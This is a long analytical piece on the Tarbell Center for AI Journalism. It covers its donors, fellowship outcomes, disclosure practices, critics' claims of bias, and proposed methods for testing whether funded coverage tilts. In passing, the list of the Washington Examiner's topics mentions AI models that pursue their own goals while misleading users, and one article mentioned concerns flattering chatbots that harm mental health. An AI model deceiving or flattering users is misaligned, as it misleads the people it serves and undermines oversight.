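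Abu-Fadel's article, which a language model drafted and people edited, also states that Tarbell committed about $400,000 over the previous four years, largely through its early-career programmes and reporting projects. That figure must be too low if it includes the fellowship. Tarbell had counted 25 placements by September 2025, and $400,000 would have paid each fellow at most $16,000. The same fundraising page gives $400,000 as the annual size of the reporting grants alone. The new fund is a big expansion, but comparing its $10 million with $400,000 overstates the increase.

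### Stories and careers

Tarbell once aimed to support 1,000 high-quality AI stories at major outlets by 2029, and now aims for 10,000 by 2030. The new target is less ambitious than it looks. A fellow who writes two articles a week for nine months produces about 78, so 30 fellows a year would pass 10,000 in a little over four years without doing any investigations. How hard the target is to meet depends on what counts as "high-quality", and a reporter who spends her whole placement on one important story would add only one to the total.

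The most useful account of the quality of Tarbell journalists' work comes from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom several of them had interviewed. He found that they had read the paper, prepared their questions and made far fewer factual errors than other reporters. Researchers complain most about failings in these areas, and an outsider could check his claims about them. He also said that the Tarbell journalists often wrote better articles than their senior colleagues, despite having less experience. By "better" he didn't mean that they agreed with him, and he said their questions were often critical.

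Hobbhahn was recommending a $10,000 donation when he wrote this, and his account covers only the reporters who contacted him. A blind comparison of fellows' articles with those of other reporters at the same outlets would be better evidence.

Other people who follow Tarbell are less sure that it uses money well. Marcus Abramovitch, who also donated, worried that it wanted to grow extremely fast and hadn't been very cost-effective, though he admitted he had done few calculations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, wasn't sure that the field needed more investment, or that people who want to do this work need fellowships. He wrote that he never has trouble finding material. But his experience is weak evidence against a shortage of investigations, because a weekly newsletter can be full of product launches and still miss a contract that nobody has leaked.

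Tarbell reports that 42 percent of its full-time fellows had gone on to journalism jobs at leading outlets by September 2025. It had made only 25 placements by then, some of them just starting, so the percentage is probably based on fewer than 25 people, and one more hire would raise it by at least four points. Tarbell rightly counts freelancers and fellows with extended placements separately, since a newsroom that keeps a fellow at Tarbell's expense hasn't yet decided whether to pay the fellow from its own budget.

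For example, Tarbell supported Kai Williams' work at Understanding AI, an independent newsletter, until the newsletter hired him. In *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*, the newsletter's publisher tells subscribers that their money now pays Williams' salary.

Williams might have found such a job without Tarbell, and many fellows might have too, because the programme selects people whom editors already like. Popper's move to Bloomberg is even weaker evidence of Tarbell's effect, because he had worked for The New York Times before receiving any support from Tarbell.

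Tarbell could estimate the fellowship's effect by comparing fellows with candidates who reached the newsroom interviews but didn't get a place, since the two groups should be similar in most respects. If half the fellows and a quarter of the runners-up were covering AI three years later, the difference would be a fair first estimate. That estimate would be too high if newsrooms are good at picking the candidates who would have succeeded anyway.

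### Whether journalism has changed AI policy

Tarbell says on its fundraising page that good reporting could hold companies to their safety promises and expose lobbying, but its list of achievements doesn't include a law or regulation that changed because of a story it paid for. In early 2025, one of its employees made the wider case for AI journalism by citing influential work from other sources: Ian Hogarth's Financial Times essay on "God-like AI", and coverage of the European Union's AI Act by Euractiv, a news site that specialises in EU policy.

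In March 2023, the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models (large models that can do many different tasks). It became the Frontier AI Taskforce and later the AI Security Institute. Hogarth, a technology investor, published his essay on April 13. The essay supposedly helped create the political will for the taskforce, which would have existed without it.

The essay may still have affected what the taskforce did. The government's early descriptions stressed British capability and wide adoption of AI as well as safety. In June it appointed Hogarth chair, and under him the taskforce focused on testing models for dangers. Many people in Westminster had read the essay, which may well have helped his chances. But that spring also brought the open letter calling for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the 22-word statement on extinction, any of which could have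 pushed ministers towards safety. Without the essay, Britain would probably have had the same taskforce under someone else, and perhaps a slower turn towards safety testing.

Even if the essay had all the effects its admirers believe it had, it would be a poor argument for hiring reporters, because Hogarth was a well-connected investor giving his opinion, and a newspaper needs only a willing editor to publish such a piece.

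In November 2023, negotiators were close to finishing the AI Act when France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Euractiv reported on their position while the talks continued. The agreement reached in December still imposed binding rules on these models, with extra duties for the most powerful.

The negotiators could learn what the three governments wanted without reading Euractiv. The European Parliament had also voted for rules on such models in June and would have had to abandon that position to accept a law without any. Some rules were therefore likely with or without Euractiv's coverage. The articles mattered more to people outside the negotiations, who learned about the dispute in time to write letters and call members of parliament. Companies that opposed the rules could also read the articles and lobby. The coverage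 may have affected how strict the rules were, but showing that it did would require finding a negotiator who changed position and establishing why.

Effects on companies are easier to trace because fewer people make the decisions. In December 2023 the technology site 404 Media reported on Civitai, a platform for AI-generated images. According to internal messages that 404 Media obtained, staff at the cloud provider OctoML thought some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML soon stopped working with Civitai. Its staff had already known about the images, so publicity is the most likely reason for the timing. The effects of Piper's articles about OpenAI's exit agreements are similarly easy to trace, and she also had the documents.

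Ida Tarbell's own influence is also hard to measure. People often credit her with the breakup of Standard Oil, which the Supreme Court ordered in 1911, seven years after her series ended. Ohio's highest court had already ruled against the company in 1892, ten years before her first article. She gave the public a detailed account of how the company operated, but nobody can know what would have happened without it.

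### Other programmes

Other nonprofits try to improve reporting in ways that Tarbell doesn't, or were already trying to before Tarbell existed. The table compares four of them, only one of which is mainly about AI.

| Programme | Purpose | Scale | Funders | Results that outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulitzer Center's AI fellowships | Investigations of AI's effects on communities | Eight fellows in the 2025 group | Foundations and individuals | Published investigations and official responses |
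| Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press | Free legal help for journalists | Lawyers across the United States | Foundations, law firms, news companies and individuals | Court rulings and released records |
| Science Media Centre (Britain) | Quick access to scientists for reporters | A small office serving the national press | Universities, charities, companies and others | Use of its experts in the news, and accuracy |
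| Covering Climate Now | Better climate reporting on every beat | Hundreds of news outlets | Foundations and individuals | Changes in members' coverage |

Tarbell once took the Pulitzer Center as its model and hoped to match its size, but their AI fellowships are quite different. The Pulitzer Center's *New Cohort of Fellows Will Ask the 'Tough Questions' About AI* (2025) announces eight journalists from four continents, who spend ten months investigating subjects such as chatbots' effects on mental health and the environmental damage caused by AI's infrastructure. A Tarbell fellow in San Francisco is better placed to find out what happens inside OpenAI, while a Pulitzer fellow is more likely to find the people whom a product has harmed. The Pulitzer Center also runs short courses on AI for reporters and editors who don't specialise in the subject. The journalist Karen Hao helped design these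 courses, which reach more people than a year-long fellowship can.

Legal help suits stories that a reporter's skill and time aren't enough to get published. An editor may drop an article based on a leaked contract, for example, for fear of a lawsuit. The Reporters Committee can review a story before publication or go to court for public records. Its results are also easier to measure than a training programme's, because a judge either orders an agency to release a document or doesn't. A court victory may still not lead to an article if the newsroom has laid off the person who requested the document.

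Science media centres try to help reporters on two-hour deadlines. The British one, which opened in 2002, gathers scientists' comments on the day's news and holds briefings where reporters can question them. It could find outside experts for general reporters who don't know whom to ask. But its staff choose which scientists to approach, so if they chose too narrowly, the same few views would appear in many newspapers at once. Choosing is harder for AI than for most subjects because many of the experts work for the companies that reporters are covering.

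Climate journalism networks come closest to what Hashim wants from newsrooms, since they encourage reporters on every beat to consider how climate change affects their stories. The Columbia Journalism Review and The Nation started one such network, Covering Climate Now, in 2019. McAllister and colleagues found that false balance was already rare by then, so the network can't have caused its decline. A network for AI reporters would also have less settled science to give its members.

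## Can donor-funded AI reporting be independent?

Donors who think advanced AI could be very dangerous supply nearly all of Tarbell's money, and Tarbell pays reporters to cover AI in other organisations' newsrooms. Critics conclude that the reporting can't be independent. Tarbell answers that its donors have no say over any story. Both could be right about the facts, because "independent" can refer to at least four safeguards:

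- no control over stories, meaning that nobody who pays for an article chooses, edits or blocks it
- a firewall between funders and fellows, meaning that donors don't deal with the reporters their money supports
- disclosure, meaning that readers can see who paid
- neutral selection, meaning that the funder doesn't favour people, subjects or newsrooms that share its view of AI

Funders can influence coverage by choosing whom or what to fund. This is a selection effect. Suppose two equally good reporters apply for one fellowship, one to investigate chatbots that encourage self-harm and the other to cover AI's use in finding new drugs. If the funder picked the applicant interested in harm every year, it would change the coverage without giving an instruction, arranging a meeting or hiding a payment.

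### Tarbell's donors

Manifund's grants database lists 17 donations to the Tarbell Center between 2022 and autumn 2026, totaling $25,993,457. Four donors gave all but about $39,000 of that.

| Donor | What it is | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker founded to give away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna; called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 | $23,100,930 | 89% |
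| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | Fund that supports the effective altruism movement | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | Nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI | $150,000 | 1% |

These figures are uncertain. Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Tarbell, cites an August 2026 Fox News report that Coefficient's own grants database showed just over $4.7 million for Tarbell, about a fifth of Manifund's figure. Coefficient may have made or published a large grant after Fox looked, since Tarbell announced its $10 million fund in October, but neither source explains the difference. Freedom Bunker also reports that Tarbell's list of supporters puts another grantmaker, Longview Philanthropy, in its top band of $1 million or more. Manifund's database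 doesn't show Longview among the largest donors, so it is probably missing at least one big gift. Tarbell itself confirms that Coefficient is its largest donor.

An organisation that gets most of its money from one donor can hardly afford to lose that donor. The Tarbell Center has shown that it will give up small sums on principle. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud in the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. But that was about 0.1 percent of Tarbell's recorded donations, so we can infer little from it about what Tarbell would do if Coefficient disliked something Tarbell had funded.

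The donors have both beliefs about AI and investments in it. Moskovitz signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, and Tallinn led the company's first funding round. Freedom Bunker says Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, and quotes Moskovitz saying they had invested "to promote safety, not racing".

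A donor who fears AI would want different coverage from a donor with a financial stake in an AI company, though critics often conflate the two motives. The first would welcome a tough article about Anthropic's safety record, while a donor protecting an investment in Anthropic would prefer tough articles about OpenAI.

### The NBC story

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The article's author was a Tarbell fellow, and one of the nonprofits it mentioned, the Future of Life Institute, was a Tarbell donor. Semafor reported that December that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC, which then added a note about the connection. The complaint was about the reporting's funding rather than its content.

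OpenAI was right that readers should have known the Institute had helped to pay the reporter. The article was about how a company treated the Institute, so the funding was relevant, however small a share of Tarbell's budget it was. But the missing disclosure didn't make the article wrong. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, told Semafor that OpenAI was trying to "discredit independent reporting" instead of addressing its findings. His reply defended the article but didn't answer the complaint about disclosure.

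A standard credit line wouldn't have solved the problem, because readers can't tell from "supported by the Tarbell Center" that the Future of Life Institute is involved. Somebody has to compare the names in each article with Tarbell's list of donors. Tarbell knows the list best, but it can't check articles before publication without breaching its own firewall, so the fellow and the editor have to do it. At NBC, they either missed the connection or didn't think it worth mentioning.

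### What readers are told

According to Abu-Fadel, Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. A request is weaker than a condition of funding, and disclosure practices vary. Freedom Bunker, which has reason to look for omissions, found a line about Tarbell's support in the biography of a fellow at The Dispatch, and credits for Tarbell and two other funders at the end of two episodes of "Machine Gods." Understanding AI told its paying subscribers about Tarbell's support when it hired Kai Williams.

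The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, another hostile article, argues that such credits do little good because most readers have never heard of Tarbell and scroll past the credits. This criticism is fair. NBC could have made the note on its story more useful by saying that Tarbell paid the reporter, that Coefficient Giving was Tarbell's largest donor, and that the Future of Life Institute, which the story discussed, was also a donor.

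The $10,000 threshold also leaves a gap. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, recommended a donation of exactly $10,000, which was too small for Tarbell's rule to require disclosure. A journalist could therefore have quoted him without disclosing that he had helped to fund their work. Hobbhahn announced the donation publicly, and it was part of the Manifund money that Tarbell later returned.

Tarbell's own newsletter, Transformer, has the most detailed policy. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) names Coefficient as the newsletter's main funder and promises a note whenever Transformer reports on a funder or interviews a funder's employee. Staff may not own shares in companies they cover. However, the disclosure rule doesn't cover companies that a funder's founders have invested in, so Transformer could write about Anthropic without mentioning Moskovitz's stake.

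Freedom Bunker complains that Hashim used Transformer to call for Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, to resign, without including a note on funding. Nvidia isn't a funder, so the policy didn't require one. Freedom Bunker wants one because Huang had quarrelled with Anthropic's chief executive over AI risk and export controls. By that reasoning, almost every article about a large AI company would need a note, so a permanent line about the Anthropic investment would be simpler.

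### The Examiner's review

In late 2025 the conservative Washington Examiner reviewed articles by that year's fellows. It found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, and that many of the angles were popular with effective altruists. Its examples included chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, threats to sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, the energy use of data centres, and models that pursue their own goals while misleading users.

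Of the topics on the Examiner's list, only misbehaving models are a distinctive worry of AI safety researchers. Deepfakes, bias and energy use are among the present harms that critics say people worried about extinction ignore. They are also ordinary subjects for AI news. Allaham and colleagues found that AI news covered present harms far more than extinction. A similar list could describe the work of many technology reporters who have never had a grant.

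The Examiner gave no counts and didn't explain how it sorted the articles, but the lack of a comparison group is a worse problem. Suppose 40 percent of the fellows' articles were about safety and regulation. The fellowship might have changed the coverage if the figure for their colleagues' AI articles was 20 percent, but if it was also 40 percent, there would be no difference to explain. The Examiner adds that negative headlines attract readers and tend to suit effective altruists. But the fellows' colleagues want readers too, which is a reason to expect negative headlines from them as well.

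Freedom Bunker's later figures have the same fault. It relays a count of 16 articles about Huang by fellows at seven outlets but doesn't say how many their colleagues wrote. Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies use, so any AI reporter would cover turmoil in its leadership. Freedom Bunker concedes that The New York Times broke the story and that no grant record connects money to a particular article.

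The price per article is also weak evidence. The Dossier calculates that Tarbell pays an average of more than $7,600 for each article it funds, and treats this as payment for frightening readers. That amount would cover about six weeks of work at the $256 a day that fellows earned in 2025, which is a modest amount of time for an investigation.

The Examiner's observation that NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs is more troubling. A newsroom that is cutting staff will find it easier to keep a reporter someone else pays for, so outside money can protect AI coverage while health or court reporting shrinks. That would change the mix of coverage readers get, even if every article was fair. OpenAI's gifts to newsrooms mostly pay for AI tools, but they would have the same effect if they paid for AI reporters.

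### The replies

Semafor's media editor, Max Tani, wrote its article and disclosed that Semafor had hosted a fellow earlier in 2025. Semafor ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani doesn't explain why, so the episode isn't evidence for either side. He thought that fellows had produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops", but that editors should think twice about taking reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view when trust in the media is so low. He also emailed an expert on ethics in nonprofit media, who declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

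Tarbell, Coefficient and the host newsrooms all responded to Tani by addressing who controls coverage. Crosson said Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Naina Bajekal, who runs communications at Coefficient and was once executive editor of TIME, said Coefficient had no involvement in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media said that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors, though none would discuss it on the record. When Tarbell announced its new fund in 2026, Kevin Roose, whose co-host Casey Newton had worked with Tarbell at Platformer, said Tarbell hadn't interfered with editorial decisions there.

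All of these people have a stake in the answer, but their accounts agree. Semafor, the Examiner and Freedom Bunker also found no instructions, changed drafts or blocked articles. On the available evidence, Tarbell doesn't control fellows' stories.

The firewalls are harder for an outsider to check. Crosson describes two, one between donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. They probably work best for a fellow at a large newspaper, whose editor has no connection to Tarbell. Transformer says it is independent of both Tarbell and its donors, but Tarbell publishes it and employs its editor.

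None of this addresses how Tarbell chooses fellows and projects, which is where the critics' argument is strongest.

### The argument from selection

The critics' case doesn't need a secret instruction. It runs as follows:

1. Tarbell's donors hold a particular view of the risks from AI.
2. Their money goes to reporters who are drawn to that subject.
3. Coverage therefore tilts towards the donors' view, though nobody tells a reporter what to write.

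The donors hold a view about AI, and Tarbell largely shares it. On its 2025 fundraising page, Tarbell wrote that advanced AI could arrive within 5 to 20 years and might pose risks to all of society. It wants every major newsroom to have a team that understands those risks, and it wants AI treated with at least as much urgency as climate change. Tani calls Tarbell "close to the AI safety movement". Bajekal describes Coefficient's position more mildly, as a belief that AI could greatly speed up science and economic growth but might also bring unprecedented risks. Many researchers with no connection to these donors would agree with that position.

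It is less clear whether the money goes to people who share that view. The best public evidence is Tarbell's recruitment notices, which have changed.

| Fellowship | Where the notice appeared | Whom it sought |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | Effective Altruism Forum | People "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence" |
| 2026–27 | Effective Altruism Forum | People "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence" |
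| 2026–27 | Mediabistro, a media jobs board | Journalists "interested in covering artificial intelligence" |
| 2027–28 | Tarbell's website | Journalists and subject experts "interested in covering artificial intelligence" |

The notice for the 2025–26 Tarbell Fellowship supports the critics. It asked for people who were already worried about AI, and it argued that people who want to reduce AI risks had neglected journalism as a career. It also said journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals & safety standards", which is a campaigner's reason for becoming a reporter. If a conservative foundation advertised for reporters "concerned about the potential risks of immigration", it would struggle to convince people that its selection was neutral.

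In November 2025 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism removed the words about concern, the remark about neglected careers and the mention of safety standards from its description, but kept the phrase about policy proposals. An optimist could answer the new description as easily as a pessimist. The change came after the NBC story and before Semafor and the Examiner published, so OpenAI's complaint may have prompted it, or Tarbell may have noticed that the old wording was a bad idea.

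The table exaggerates the change, because the plainest wording comes from places that ordinary journalists read. Mediabistro's *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship* shows that Tarbell was recruiting well outside effective altruism for 2026–27, while still addressing effective altruists in their own terms. The Tarbell Center's own page uses almost the same words as the jobs board. Notices affect who applies but don't show whom Tarbell picks. Host newsrooms also interview candidates and can reject them, but they choose only among people who have passed Tarbell's screening.

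Reporting grants raise a similar question. Creative Writing News says an "independent panel of experienced journalists" judges the applications and names five people. The panel may be independent of the donors, but three of its five members have worked with Tarbell in other ways. Hashim edits Tarbell's newsletter. Timothy B. Lee edits Understanding AI, which hosted Williams, and Newton founded Platformer, another host. The other two members are Sharon Weinberger of The Wall Street Journal and Scott Rosenberg, formerly of Axios. The grant for Newton's show came from the separate fund for newsrooms, so his place on the panel doesn't mean he judged his own application.

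Tarbell also selects by subject, though any technology editor might choose most of the new fund's priorities, as Roush lists them. A harder test would be whether Tarbell funds a proposal that could embarrass its donors. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had "effectively created", was paying for fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices. Funding a similar investigation would be good evidence that Tarbell selects neutrally, while rejecting a strong proposal for one would give critics evidence of bias, which they currently lack.

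The step from selection to tilted coverage is the weakest part of the argument. Semafor reports that some fellows' scoops were positive about AI and some were critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The critical stories about Anthropic are evidence against the charge that the donors are protecting an investment, but not against the charge that they want people to fear AI, because an alarming article about Anthropic would serve that purpose too.

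Articles about AI's benefits would be evidence against a negative tilt in coverage, and the Examiner acknowledges "a handful" of them. In October 2025, the fellow at the South China Morning Post wrote about a Chinese company that said AI had made its research more efficient, and a few days later about a study suggesting that flattering chatbots could harm mental health. The Examiner treats the second article as undercutting the first, but most editors would expect a reporter on the AI beat to write both. A few positive articles still can't rule out a tilt, because that depends on the proportion of positive to negative coverage.

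Concern about a subject doesn't by itself make a reporter unfair. Many health reporters worry about smoking, and that doesn't make their articles on it less accurate. Tarbell's journalists asked Hobbhahn critical questions even though he runs a safety organisation.

Much AI news already starts from a company's announcement, so a donor-funded reporter who spends nine months on safety claims may move a newspaper's coverage closer to balance. But two opposite biases don't cancel out for someone who reads only one of the articles, and a donor isn't the right person to decide how much correction the news needs.

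### How to test for a tilt

A researcher could settle much of this by comparing fellows' articles with AI articles that colleagues on the same beat published at the same outlet in the same months. An assistant would first remove bylines, biographies and funding notes so that coders wouldn't know who wrote each article. The coders would then record each article's subject, whether it described harms or benefits, whom it quoted and whether it gave the company's reply. Specialists would check a sample against the original documents for errors and exaggeration.

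The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 60 percent of fellows' articles and 50 percent of colleagues' articles were mainly about harm. With n articles in each group, the usual 95 percent margin of error on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

The margin of error is about 19 percentage points with 50 articles in each group and about 7 with 400, so a ten-point difference could easily be chance in the smaller sample. Even 400 might not be enough, because the formula is valid only if the articles are independent of one another. The 2025 group had only 16 fellows, and one who wrote many articles about deepfakes could shift the result. Combining several years of fellows would help.

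The way editors assign stories could also mislead the researcher. An editor might give safety stories to a fellow trained in AI safety and assign funding rounds to other reporters. The fellow's articles would then differ from her colleagues' even though the outlet's overall coverage hadn't changed. To test whether fellows change overall coverage, the researcher would measure how each outlet's total AI coverage changed after a fellow arrived, then compare that with the change at similar outlets that had no fellow.

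If fellows wrote no more about harm than their colleagues did, the critics' conclusion would be wrong even if Tarbell preferred applicants who were worried about AI. If fellows wrote more about harm but made no more errors, the donors' money would have changed which subjects readers hear about, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that was good. Tarbell would have a much more serious problem if fellows also exaggerated risks or left out companies' replies more often than their colleagues did.

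An outside researcher could separately test whether Tarbell favours applicants who are more worried about an AI catastrophe. The researcher would ask every applicant how likely they think one is, hide the answers from the people choosing, and see whether the more worried applicants were chosen more often than others with similar scores on the work test. Finding out whether the notices had attracted an unusually worried group in the first place would also require asking AI reporters in general the same question, which nobody seems to have done.
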